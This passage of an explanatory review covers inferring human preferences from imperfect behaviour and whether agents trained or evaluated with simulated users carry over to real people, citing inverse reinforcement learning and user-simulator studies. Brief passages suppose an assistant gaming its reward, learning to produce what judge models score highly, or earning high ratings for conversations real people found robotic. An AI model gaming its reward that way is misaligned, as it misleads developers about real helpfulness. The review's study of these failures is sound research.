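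Hong and colleagues then collected data from ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The agent had to infer the location of the landing pad from how people flew. Players often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The researchers trained a model to imitate the players, then gave the agent a series of human models that combined this imitator with a near-perfect pilot in different proportions. The agent's estimates improved as the imitator's share increased.

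This test was fairly easy because the agent had only one number to estimate and each improvement to its model of the person added something exactly right. In practice, a researcher might fix one fault in a human model but leave others that had been cancelling it out, which could make the estimates worse.

### Which mistakes a human model can tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which mistakes are harmless when the agent has unlimited data. The table shows their results for an agent that assumes Boltzmann choice.

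| What the agent gets wrong | Is the best plan still right? | Is the ranking of all plans still right? |
|---|---|---|
| The value of β | Yes | Yes |
| The pattern of errors, though the best action is still the most common | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| The best action is not the most common | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| The discount factor γ | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| What each action leads to | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

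An agent that assumes perfect choices is more fragile, because its model doesn't allow for mistakes. The traveller who follows the list belongs in the third row if they care about duration, because they then choose the flight they like less 80% of the time.

A wrong β only rescales the weights when data is unlimited, but with few observations it can make the agent much too confident, as it did in the calibration example.

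More surprisingly, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even a tiny error in γ can lead to an estimate almost unrelated to the true values. Potential shaping explains why. In the railway station example, the bonus for arriving and the penalty for leaving cancelled out because γ was 0.9. A bonus of 900 and a penalty of 1,000 would also cancel out, so an agent that assumes γ = 0.9 could include them in its estimate and still fit the person's behaviour.

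If the person's γ is actually 0.89, the penalty is worth only 890 on arrival, and a one-step visit gains 10. When other rewards are around 1, an agent that plans with this estimate and the correct γ will head for the station whether or not the person wants to go there. Larger bonuses would have the same effect with a smaller error in γ. A small mistake about what each action leads to can have a similar effect, by changing the balance between chance outcomes.

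Small errors in the observed behaviour can matter too. A traveller with a weight of −0.01 on price and β = 2 chooses X over Y 50.3% of the time, and one with a weight of +0.01 chooses it 49.7% of the time. Their preferences are opposite, but an agent could easily confuse them. The mistake would be harmless if both were nearly indifferent to price, but the same choices could come from people who care a great deal about price and choose very carelessly.

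These results seem to contradict the more hopeful ones. Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring the straight-line distance between reward functions, for assuming that one reward function fits the data best, and for not showing when log-concavity holds. But Skalse and Abate's results cover the worst case among all possible reward functions, and they acknowledge that restricting the possibilities could remove some of the bad cases. In the lava experiment, the agent could vary only the value of the goal, so it could not invent a bonus for visiting a railway station. A flexible neural network that can assign any reward to any step can go wrong in many more ways.

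*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a result about a person who is slightly wrong about their objective but pursues the same mistaken objective everywhere. With enough data, the reward function learned from this person works about as well in new surroundings as the person's own behaviour would. The result doesn't cover the traveller who follows the list, because no single preference about flights explains choices that change with the list's order.

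The agent can also be wrong about which options the person had. If a traveller's search filter hid flight Y, their choice of flight X is not evidence that they prefer X to Y. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) note that Rachel Freedman and colleagues found that this kind of mistake is catastrophic in some cases.

### When mistakes reveal values

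People's mistakes can make their values easier to infer if the agent models the mistakes correctly. Chan and colleagues showed this with a simulated driver merging between two cars. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way whether or not they care a lot about speed, so the agent learns almost nothing about how much they care. A driver who plans three steps ahead merges normally if they don't care much about speed, but goes off the road to overtake if they care a lot.

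There were four possible reward functions, and the agent knew how far ahead each driver planned. The table shows the agent's −log(probability) score for the true values.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Score | Equivalent probability for the true values |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.82 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.38 | 25%, the same as guessing |

Chan and colleagues also ran tests in small random environments with 64 possible reward functions. Every kind of irrationality except loss aversion was, at some strength, more informative than perfect rationality. They proved that Boltzmann choice reveals everything in some cases where perfectly rational behaviour reveals nothing. For example, a perfectly rational traveller always picks the cheaper of two otherwise identical flights, whether they care about price a little or a lot. A Boltzmann traveller picks it more often the more they care, so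 an agent that knows β can work out how strong the preference is.

The benefit disappears if the agent has the wrong model of how people choose. Suppose a short-sighted person walks to a small reward because a larger one is too far away for them to consider. An agent that assumes Boltzmann choice will conclude that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one. In these experiments, agents that assumed Boltzmann choice sometimes did worse than if they had ignored the behaviour and kept their prior.

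The agent didn't need a perfect model of the person's mistakes, though. When it knew the type of mistake but not the strength, it often still did much better than when it assumed Boltzmann choice. It also did better when it knew that the person was short-sighted but used the wrong formula for it. But each simulated person had only one bias, whereas real people have several, some of which psychologists may not know about.

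### Learning the mistakes instead of assuming them

If researchers can't list every bias, the agent could try to learn how people plan from data. Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but an agent that attributes everything to a preference for immediate rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so the student can write it again.

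Shah and colleagues tested two ways of learning a person's planner with a neural network, using 8,000 demonstrations on random grids. In the first, the agent knew the true rewards for 7,000 demonstrations, learned from these how the person planned, and used this to infer the rewards for the other 1,000. In the second, the agent knew none of the rewards. The network started as a copy of an optimal planner, and the agent then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the behaviour.

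The researchers used 12 simulated people, including short-sighted, overconfident and easily tempted ones. Half of the 12 also made random errors. The researchers measured what share of the maximum true reward an optimal planner would earn using the agent's estimates. The last column shows how often the agent correctly predicted an optimal person's actions on new grids.

| Method | Reward, average of all 12 | Reward, optimal person | Reward, optimal person with random errors | Actions predicted, optimal person |
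|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal choice | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% | 61.3% |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann choice | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% | 59.8% |
| Learned, some rewards known | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% | 62.0% |
| Learned, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% | 63.6% |
| Learned, without that start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact planner, no network | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% | 25.7% |

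On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming one, but the network could only approximate planning, which reduced its performance. For the optimal person, an exact planner earned 98.1% of the maximum reward, about ten percentage points more than the learned planners. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximation was larger than the gain from learning. However, the exact planner did very badly with an otherwise optimal person who made random errors, so its advantage depends on knowing roughly how the person behaves.

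The version without an optimal start predicted actions best, but its estimates of the rewards were nearly useless. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument gives us reason to expect this, because a flexible planner can fit someone's behaviour even when it is paired with the wrong values.

Both successful methods relied on normative assumptions. One assumed that people are close to optimal, and the other that the true rewards are known for some tasks. Those rewards are easy to know in a simulation but hard to know for real people unless researchers assign them goals. Both methods also assumed that a person plans in the same way on similar tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks.

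More recent papers address narrower problems. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) aims to estimate biases in what people pay attention to. It builds on a theory that people plan with a simplified picture of their surroundings. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) infers the reward function of someone who is still learning a task, whereas most earlier methods assumed that a person's way of behaving was fixed.

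### Separating goals from beliefs

Some bad choices come from false beliefs, as when a person walks to a closed noodle shop thinking it is open. An agent that shares the person's goal but knows more about the world should choose differently. To do this, it has to work out which part of the person's behaviour came from the goal and which part from the belief.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) studies this problem for people who compare two short clips of behaviour. In the paper's example, a robot on a grid has to reach treasure quickly. Clip A shows it taking one step left, away from the treasure, and clip B shows it taking two steps towards it. A person who thinks the left edge of the grid connects to the right edge, as in some video games, may prefer A because they see it as a shortcut.

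Many methods assume that people add up the rewards within each clip. With a reward of −1 per step, A then scores −1 and B scores −2, so everyone should prefer A, even people who think it leads to a dead end. Another method assumes that people judge how good each move is, given correct beliefs about the grid. If the person wrongly believes in the shortcut and chooses A, the agent will conclude that they want the robot to be at the left edge.

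Marklund and Van Roy instead assume that people add what they expect to happen next:

score of a clip = rewards within the clip + V(final situation)

V is the future reward the person expects, and this expectation can be wrong. Suppose the treasure is worth 10 and is really five steps away after clip A and two after clip B.

| Person's belief | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
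| The edges don't connect | −1 + 5 = 4 | −2 + 8 = 6 | B |
| The edges connect, so A ends one step from the treasure | −1 + 9 = 8 | −2 + 8 = 6 | A |

The rewards are the same in both rows, and only V changes. The agent can separate the rewards from V by comparing clips that end in the same place, because V is then equal for both clips and only the rewards within them can explain the person's choice. Once it has learned the rewards, it can discard the person's V and plan with its own knowledge of the grid. In chess, the same method should let an agent learn that someone prefers clips in which they capture the queen only because they expect this to help them win.

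Marklund and Van Roy proved that the method recovers a reward function matching the person's goals under two assumptions. First, some reward function can express the person's preferences about the long-run future. Second, the person compares clips by consistently imagining how each would continue, and thinks that no clip permanently affects how often each situation occurs. The result holds even if the imagined future is completely wrong.

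This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the result depends on normative assumptions. The method treats a false belief as a mistake but everything else in the person's comparisons as evidence of what they want. If someone always chose the clip on the left of the screen, the method would not infer their goals correctly.

### People who disown their choices

All these methods assume that a person has true values and that their behaviour expresses them imperfectly. A smoker who buys cigarettes every morning and says every evening that she wants to quit is a harder case. An agent that goes only by her purchases may order her more cigarettes. But an agent that goes by what she says also has to assume that she is saying what she wants, and people sometimes say what they think they ought to want.

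One answer is to treat the purchases as giving in to temptation. Under the hyperbolic discounting model that Evans and colleagues used for Alice and the donut shop, the smoker would prefer to quit when cigarettes are some way off, but buy them when she is in the shop. If she understands her own weakness, she may walk home by a route that avoids the shop or buy nicotine patches. Someone who simply wanted to smoke would have little reason to do either, so these actions are evidence that she wants to quit.

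Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies here too. An agent could just as well treat the patches as the mistake and the cigarettes as what the smoker really wants. Treating the cigarettes as the mistake means assuming that people's plans express their values better than their impulses do. Most people would probably accept that assumption for cigarettes, but it is less convincing for someone who plans to work every weekend and keeps giving in to the temptation to see friends.

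A deeper objection is that people may not have fixed values to find. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments where the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and others where the order of questions changed the values people reported. They also describe people who, after hearing an argument, changed their minds about which choice in a betting puzzle was rational. If an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for a bottle of wine, there may be no exact true price for an agent to estimate.

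An agent may not need an exact price. If someone would pay between $10 and $20 depending on how the question is worded, the agent can safely buy the wine at $8 and leave it at $30. It needs to ask only about prices within that range, where its wording may influence the answer. This is similar to bounding regret over a range of plausible values, except that the range reflects how much the person's own valuation varies, rather than the agent's uncertainty about it. This approach works less well for the smoker, because her two preferences call for opposite actions.

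Another reply is that some apparent changes in values are really changes in knowledge. A person who tries several restaurants before settling on one may have had the same tastes throughout. Methods that model people as learners can allow for this, but they don't determine which values the agent should serve if the tastes themselves change.

Researchers can use a simulation to test whether an agent recognises when it can't tell what someone wants, although the simulation won't show what a real smoker wants. They can create two simulated smokers who buy cigarettes, complain and pay for patches with the same probabilities, and specify that one wants to smoke and the other wants to quit. If both types are equally common, no agent can identify their values correctly more than half the time on average, and a well-calibrated one will assign each possibility a 50% probability. With real smokers,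 the agent would also need to know how common each type is, which it can't learn from their behaviour.

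## How agents trained on simulated people perform with real ones

Several research groups have trained or tested agents with simulated people and then repeated the test with real ones. Most measured how much the agent helped, or how closely the simulated people resembled real ones. Few could check whether the agent had estimated anyone's values correctly.

### Cooking with a partner

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) describes one of the earlier experiments, which used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it, and they earn 20 points for each soup. Both cooks know the goal, so there are no hidden values to estimate, and the experiment tests only whether the agent helps.

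Researchers often train game-playing agents by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. This works well in competitive games such as Go, because an opponent who plays worse than expected is easier to beat. In a cooperative game, a partner's mistake hurts both players. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, the agent makes a move that will earn 8 points if its partner responds perfectly, but the partner makes a mistake and they earn 1.

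One study compared self-play agents with an agent that had practised with a simulated person, cloned from recordings of people playing together. In the tests, a second clone, made from different recordings, stood in for a real person. The self-play agents scored very well when paired with themselves but far worse with this clone. The agent that had practised with a simulated person did much better with it.

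Sixty people then played with one agent each, in five kitchens. The agent trained with the clone earned significantly more than the others overall. It was ahead in three kitchens and about level with the best of the others in the remaining two. Its advantage was smaller than in the simulation, probably because people adapt. In one kitchen, the self-play agents always carried the soup out by the same route, even when someone was standing in the way. People learned to keep clear, which the clone could not do.

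The clone also moved more erratically than a self-play agent, so practising with it may have helped simply by exposing the agent to more situations. Later experiments support this explanation, though Carroll and colleagues thought it unlikely. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse (2021) describes an agent that practised with many self-play agents, including unskilled versions saved early in their training. It did better with real people than an agent trained with a clone, although none of its partners had learned from human data. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) also trained an agent on situations that might arise with unfamiliar partners. They concluded that most failures in Overcooked come from training on too few situations, and that the game is therefore a poor test of coordination.

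Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained an agent with a variety of partners and kitchens. The agent also learned to predict what would happen next, which requires anticipating its partner's moves. In a test with 73 people in two kitchens, it scored higher than five other agents, even though four of them had trained in those kitchens and it had not. People also found it more adaptable and less frustrating.

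Using a variety of simulated people in training can apparently make up for their lack of realism when everyone wants the same thing, but it is less clear that this would work for estimating values. Practising with many kinds of simulated cook can prepare an agent for a partner who takes an odd route to the pot, but variety in training doesn't show the agent whether a person who keeps choosing expensive flights likes them or has misread the prices.

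### Flights, houses and pictures

Two experiments described earlier did require the agent to infer something hidden, and both gave encouraging results. Language models trained to copy the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations to simulated customers also learned from real people's flight choices, although less accurately. In Minecraft, AssistanceZero, trained with a partly cloned builder, worked out which house real players were building and saved them work. Only the flight experiment tested estimates of people's own preferences, because the researchers assigned the Minecraft players their goal.

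M R and colleagues' picture assistant also had to discover an assigned goal. It had trained only with role-playing simulators, but it helped real people too in a preregistered study.

Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, studied people's own preferences. Their assistant decides when to interrupt someone with a suggestion, how to phrase it, and how much to do without asking. It first learned from simulated weeks in the lives of 1,000 personas, then adapted to each real user from simple feedback. In a study with 34 people, participants more often preferred the personalised assistant's responses, and their satisfaction and trust grew over several sessions.

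This mainly tests how well the assistant helped people, because their satisfaction doesn't show that it estimated their preferences correctly. The assistant also kept learning from the participants, so the growth in satisfaction can't all be credited to training on simulated personas.

### Assistants that differ only in the simulator

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small language model with different simulated users and kept everything else the same to isolate the simulator's effect.

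A language model extracted each simulated user's aim, such as rewriting a text concisely, from a real conversation. The assistant saw only the user's messages. After up to five exchanges, two judge models that knew the aim scored the conversation from 0 to 10, and the average score was the assistant's reward.

In this experiment, the user has a hidden goal stated in words, and a judge model decides how well the assistant has served it. There are no numerical weights to compare with an estimate, so the experiment tests how well the assistant helps the user, not how accurately it estimates the user's values.

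Suh and colleagues used four main simulators:

- a basic role-playing simulator, which had only the aim and some instructions about acting as a user
- a role-playing simulator that began with a real user's first message
- a role-playing simulator with a persona, such as an impatient user
- a fine-tuned simulator, trained on what users wrote in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models.

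They then recruited 283 people for writing tasks, such as a blog post or a personal statement. Each person chose a topic from a list and worked on it with two anonymous assistants side by side. For at least five turns, the person picked the better response, and the conversation continued from there.

| Comparison | Win rate for the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with basic role-playing simulator vs untrained | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
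| Trained with fine-tuned simulator vs untrained | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator vs trained with basic role-playing simulator | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

Training an assistant with the basic role-playing simulator made no detectable difference to real people. The assistant's scores in training did not predict this. Suh and colleagues show why by testing each assistant with simulators that were not used to train it. The scores below are the judges' averages, rescaled to 0–100.

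| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with basic role-playing simulator | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Role-playing with a persona | 63.1 | 79.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The two trained assistants look equally good when tested with the basic role-playing simulator, but the one trained by role-playing is almost ten points behind when tested with either fine-tuned simulator. Suh and colleagues explain that role-playing simulators are cooperative and predictable, so an assistant trained with them sees only a narrow range of conversations. Real users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. The researchers also compared another assistant trained by role-playing with the one trained on the fine-tuned simulator,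 and the gap between them widened as conversations with the fine-tuned simulator went on.

This explanation may be incomplete. Even with the unfamiliar fine-tuned simulator, the assistant trained by role-playing scored 12 points higher than the untrained one, but real people saw no improvement. The trained assistant may partly have learned to produce what the judges score highly, since the same kind of score served as its reward.

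Suh and colleagues also tested the assistants on WildBench, which is built from 1,024 real conversations, using different judge models. The assistant trained with the basic role-playing simulator beat the untrained one 55% of the time. Starting with a real message raised this to 60%, and adding personas raised it to 61%. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 68% of the time. The fine-tuned simulator's advantage over the basic one was largest in creative writing and not significant in mathematics or coding, where success depends less on understanding the user. WildBench comes from the same source as the fine-tuned simulator's training data, which may have favoured that simulator, but the experiment with real people supports the same conclusion.

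Using a larger language model for the role-playing simulator brought no significant gain. Enlarging the fine-tuned simulator from 14 billion to 32 billion parameters raised the win rate over the untrained assistant from 68% to 75%. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently without becoming more like a real user, while a larger fine-tuned model imitates real messages more closely.

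The simulator can also supply the reward. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), assistants trained on simulators' own feedback met more of the users' requirements than assistants trained on an outside judge's scores. But another judge model counted how many requirements were met, so we don't know whether people would notice the difference.

### Simulated customers who are too easy to serve

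Researchers also use simulated users to test trained agents. On τ-bench, a widely used test of customer service, an agent handles airline bookings and shop orders for a simulated customer. A program then checks whether the company's database is in the right state.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer instead. Following written instructions, they together did each of the 165 tasks three times. The researchers also ran 31 simulators on the same tasks with the same agent. They trained no agents, so the experiment tests only whether simulated customers resemble real people. The table compares GPT-4o with the human participants.

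| Share of the customer's messages that | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Are short | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| Are polite | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| Express uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Switch to a different approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

Simulated customers often gave their name, email address and order number all at once, while a person might just ask for help with a return. They also complained less than people did when things went wrong. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

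Zhou and colleagues combine such comparisons into a score out of 100, the User-Sim Index. For each kind of behaviour, they calculate

similarity = 100 × 2 × (smaller rate) / (simulated rate + human rate)

For GPT-4o's politeness, the similarity is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or 48. Averaging the similarities within each area gives four scores, for style, sharing information, asking for clarification and reacting to problems. A fifth score compares the agent's success with simulated customers to its success with real ones on tasks of similar difficulty, and a sixth compares the two groups' ratings of the agent. The index is the average of all six scores. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while groups of real people compared with one another scored 92.7.

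The index compares averages across all customers, so a simulator can match the human rate of politeness without varying from person to person as people do. It is also a poor measure of values, because a simulated customer could write short, irritable messages and still ask for a flight that the person it represents would hate.

The simulators' ratings were too positive. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the participants, its scores for how human the agent seemed were higher than theirs by more than half the length of the scale. It also gave higher scores for willingness to use the agent again, but slightly lower scores for whether the task was complete. An agent trained on such ratings could earn high rewards for conversations that real people found robotic.

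The database check did not match people's judgements either. Of the conversations that failed the check, people considered 71% successful. Of those that passed, they considered 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some people may have been wrong, since a customer can't see the database. But the check can't distinguish an agent that completes a task from one that correctly refuses a request the company's rules forbid.

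Simulators fine-tuned on real users' messages did poorly on this test, which seems to contradict Suh and colleagues' findings. UserLM-8B, for example, scored only 62.0 and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Much of the difference probably comes from the tasks. A τ-bench customer has to follow detailed instructions about particular orders, which small fine-tuned models do badly, whereas the users in the writing experiment needed only a general aim. The studies also measured different things, since this test scored how closely simulators resemble real users, and a simulator can score poorly on that and still be useful for training agents.

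Telling a simulator to behave more like a person does not reliably work. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a persona based on their findings, its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, even though some of its habits became more human. *AutoSim* (2026) reports a similar problem in conversational search, where simulated users averaged 37.5 words per message and real users 12.8. New instructions changed such averages, but a program could still easily tell simulated sessions from real ones, and closing the gap required changing the model's weights.

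Some simulators match real people more closely in certain respects. The simulated users in *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), which tests assistants in a virtual kitchen, reproduced most of the differences between kinds of people, such as how much they trusted the assistant. But they spoke to the assistant far more often than real people did, perhaps because the program repeatedly prompted them to decide whether to speak.

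### Which people a simulation fits

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked whether τ-bench's simulated customers represent some people better than others. They first changed only the language model that played the customer, and the same agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. In the United States, they compared white speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Participants did shopping tasks from a set of 18, with three from each of six difficulty levels. The levels ranged from tasks the agent never completed with a simulated customer to tasks it always completed.

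The table shows results for participants aged 18 to 34, starting with the groups that the simulation fits best. The middle column is the average difference between the agent's success rates with real and simulated customers at each difficulty level.

| Participants | Average gap from simulation, in percentage points | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
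| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, AAVE | 18.9 | 41.0% |

Success rates did not differ significantly between countries, but with all ages combined, there was a statistically significant difference between the two American dialects. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of AAVE. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was almost 19 percentage points, though that group included only 22 AAVE speakers.

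An overall success rate can hide these errors. By design, the agent's success rate with simulated customers averaged 50% across the six levels. Its average with speakers of Standard American English was almost the same. At individual levels, the simulation was off by an average of 11.7 points for these speakers, but it was too high at some levels and too low at others, so the errors mostly cancelled out.

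American participants succeeded in 31% of the tasks that the agent had never completed with simulated customers. Some of this difference is probably luck, since a task that failed five times out of five might succeed on the sixth. On tasks that the agent completed 60% of the time with simulated customers, the American participants succeeded only 39% of the time.

The causes of failure differed too. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24% of those with people, who more often misunderstood their instructions or only partly followed them. A developer who relied on the simulation might therefore work on the agent's use of its tools when it most needed to handle confused customers better.

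Like the larger τ-bench experiment, this one tests how closely simulated people resemble real ones. The participants pursued assigned goals, so an agent's failure isn't evidence that it misjudged their values.

### Simulated versions of the same people

*PRISM-X* comes closer to individual preferences. Its 530 participants, from 52 countries, had rated AI responses two years earlier. They now talked to four versions of a language model without knowing which was which:

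- a generic model
- a model fine-tuned on everyone's earlier ratings
- a model fine-tuned to adapt to each participant's own ratings
- a model with a written description of the participant in its instructions.

GPT-4o then played each participant in the same experiment. Its instructions included the person's demographic details, their account of their values and their description of how AI should behave.

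Overall, the simulated participants ranked the four models in the same order as the real ones, with the individually fine-tuned model first and the model with a written description last. But the simulated participants' preferences were poor predictors of their real counterparts' preferences.

| Method of predicting a person's favourite model | Correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0% |
| Simulated person holds their own conversations | 32.3% |
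| Simulated person reads the real person's conversations | 40.1% |
| The real person's own ratings | 68.8% |

Simulated people who held their own conversations had a strong bias towards whichever model came first. They ranked the first model best 45% of the time and the last one best 7% of the time, whereas real people had only a slight bias, towards the last model. The simulated people's bias helps to explain how the overall ranking could be right when so many individual choices were wrong. The researchers shuffled the order of the models for every trial, so the bias favoured each model equally often and had little effect on the overall ranking, though it could still decide any single person's answer. Without the shuffling, the overall ranking could have been wrong as well.

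The simulated people also talked differently from real ones. They preferred general topics such as work–life balance, while real people brought up abortion, immigration and recent news. An AI grader gave the simulated people's messages 2.3 out of 10 for naturalness and the real people's 7.3. It also rated the simulated people's messages as much more flattering.

In real conversations, flattery by the user or the model slightly increased flattery by the other in the next turn. But when a simulated person flattered the model, the model became slightly less flattering in response. A developer who tested only with simulated people could therefore miss that users and models tend to encourage each other's flattery.

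*PRISM-X* tests how closely simulated people resemble real ones, including whether a simulated person can predict a particular individual's preferences. It doesn't test agents trained on simulated people, because its personalised models learned from real ratings. Even with this real data, participants rated the individually fine-tuned model only 1.5 points out of 100 higher than the one fine-tuned on everyone's ratings.

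### Learning a writing style

In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) tested agents that try to learn preferences from behaviour. An agent summarises a Wikipedia article, and a user edits the summary to suit an audience, such as young children watching television or busy managers. The agent then tries to write the next summary in a style that needs less editing.

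Gröner and Chiou compared two agents that learned in different ways with a third that learned nothing. One looked back at the last five summaries and their edited versions. The other kept a list of preferences, which it updated after each edit. The researchers measured how similar each summary was to its edited version.

With simulated users, both learning agents did better than the non-learning agent after a single edit, then improved no further. With 30 real people, the agent that looked back at examples did not improve significantly over ten summaries. The agent with the running list improved significantly, but only eight people used it, and all of them seemed to edit mainly by cutting sentences. Gröner and Chiou did not trust this improvement and concluded that neither method had helped real people.

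GPT-4o played the user and also wrote the summaries, so the agent only had to learn how another copy of itself would write for children. GPT-4o's edits were more extreme and consistent than people's. The summaries for children that it edited averaged 157 tokens (short pieces of text), compared with 88 for those edited by people. One agent noticed that a person had shortened a summary a lot, but it did not record how long the summary should be, so its later summaries were no shorter.

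This study only partly tests how well the agent estimates preferences, because the researchers assigned the audience and never compared the agent's estimates with a list of true preferences. It is also a weak test of whether such learning can help people. The researchers recruited 76 people but analysed results from only 30, because the others dropped out, finished too quickly or left the first summary unchanged. Each of the three groups had only 8 to 13 people, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest benefit.

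### Why the results differ

Training with role-playing simulators produced a useful assistant in the study by M R and colleagues but not in the one by Suh and colleagues, probably because the simulated users had different tasks. The picture assistant's simulated users only had to answer questions from a description, which language models do fairly well. In the writing experiment, the basic role-playing simulator had to decide what to say next, so its tendency to cooperate affected the whole conversation.

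The rewards also differed. The picture assistant earned its reward by recovering particular missing details, and AssistanceZero by placing the right blocks. It is hard to earn either reward without helping the user. An assistant scored on a judge's overall impression of a conversation can more easily raise its score in ways that real people don't care about.

Assigned goals make success with real people easier to measure, but they also make the agent's job easier. A Minecraft player with a blueprint has one definite goal, and almost everything they do serves it. People may behave less consistently when they follow their own preferences, which would help explain why the flight assistants did worse with real customers.

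Real people may also put less effort into editing than simulated ones. A simulated editor doesn't get tired, so it will rewrite a whole summary to suit its audience, while a person may delete two sentences because that is the quickest way to finish. An agent that learned from the simulated editor could then assume that the person liked everything they left in.

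## How to test whether a simulated person represents real people

The User-Sim Index measures how closely simulated customers resemble real ones in conversation, but not in how they act on their values. To test whether simulated people act on their values as real people do, researchers need to compare them with real people whose goal is known.

### Giving real people a known goal

For decades, economists have given people known values by paying them. *Experimental economics* (Smith, 1976) set out a method called induced value, which the economics website Econlib describes as a standard tool. In Smith's example, the experimenter pays a buyer a set amount for each quantity of an imaginary good. If the first unit earns $5, it is worth $5 to the buyer, whatever they think of the good itself. This works only if the payment depends on what people do and outweighs their other motives, such as wanting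 to finish the session quickly.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compared two models of human preference by assigning people a goal. They taught people a delivery game in which a van drives around a grid. Reaching the destination earns $50, hitting a sheep costs $50, and each move on an ordinary road costs $1. Participants played the game, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips of the van. After removing people who misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

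The first model applies Boltzmann choice to the total reward within each clip, as many artificial teachers do. The second applies it to regret, which here means how much the van's moves reduce the best total it could have earned:

regret of a clip = V(start) − [rewards within the clip + V(end)]

V is the most the van can still earn from a given position. Suppose the van starts five moves from the destination, so V is 50 − 4 = 46. In one clip it moves two squares closer, so V rises to 48 and the regret is 46 − (−2 + 48) = 0. In the other it moves two squares further away, so V falls to 44 and the regret is 4. Both clips cost $2, so the first model predicts that people will choose between them at random. With β = 1, the second model predicts that 98% will prefer the clip where the van gets closer.

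For clips with the same start, regret gives the same ranking as Marklund and Van Roy's score if the person correctly expects the van to play perfectly after the clip ends.

Knox and colleagues scored each model by the average −log(probability) it gave to people's answers, so lower is better. Guessing scores 0.69, the summed-reward model scored 0.62, and the regret model scored 0.57. The regret model's score is still equivalent to giving each person's actual answer a probability of only 57%, so a simulated person built on it would often disagree with a real one.

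Because the researchers had set the goal, they could also check the values learned from these answers. With roughly 20 to 90 answers, the regret model led to near-perfect driving more often than the summed-reward model did. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-perfect driving. However, the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons only to help the summed-reward model, which produced driving worse than random moves without that batch.

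Under the summed-reward model, a cost of $1 per move and a payment of $1 per move produce the same preferences. The clips in each pair have the same number of moves, so adding $2 to every move raises both totals equally. But a van that is paid for each move earns more by never arriving. If an artificial teacher only adds up rewards, its answers don't show whether moving is a cost or a payment. Real people also consider where a clip leads, so a simulation with such a teacher may understate what an agent could learn from real people.

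How well a model fits also depends on how researchers ask people for their preferences. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used the same game to try to make people's preferences fit the models more closely. The table compares a control group with people steered towards each model.

| Change to the procedure | People per group | Fit of the summed-reward model | Fit of the regret model |
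|---|---|---|---|
| Show each clip's total or regret | 39 to 43 | Better | Better |
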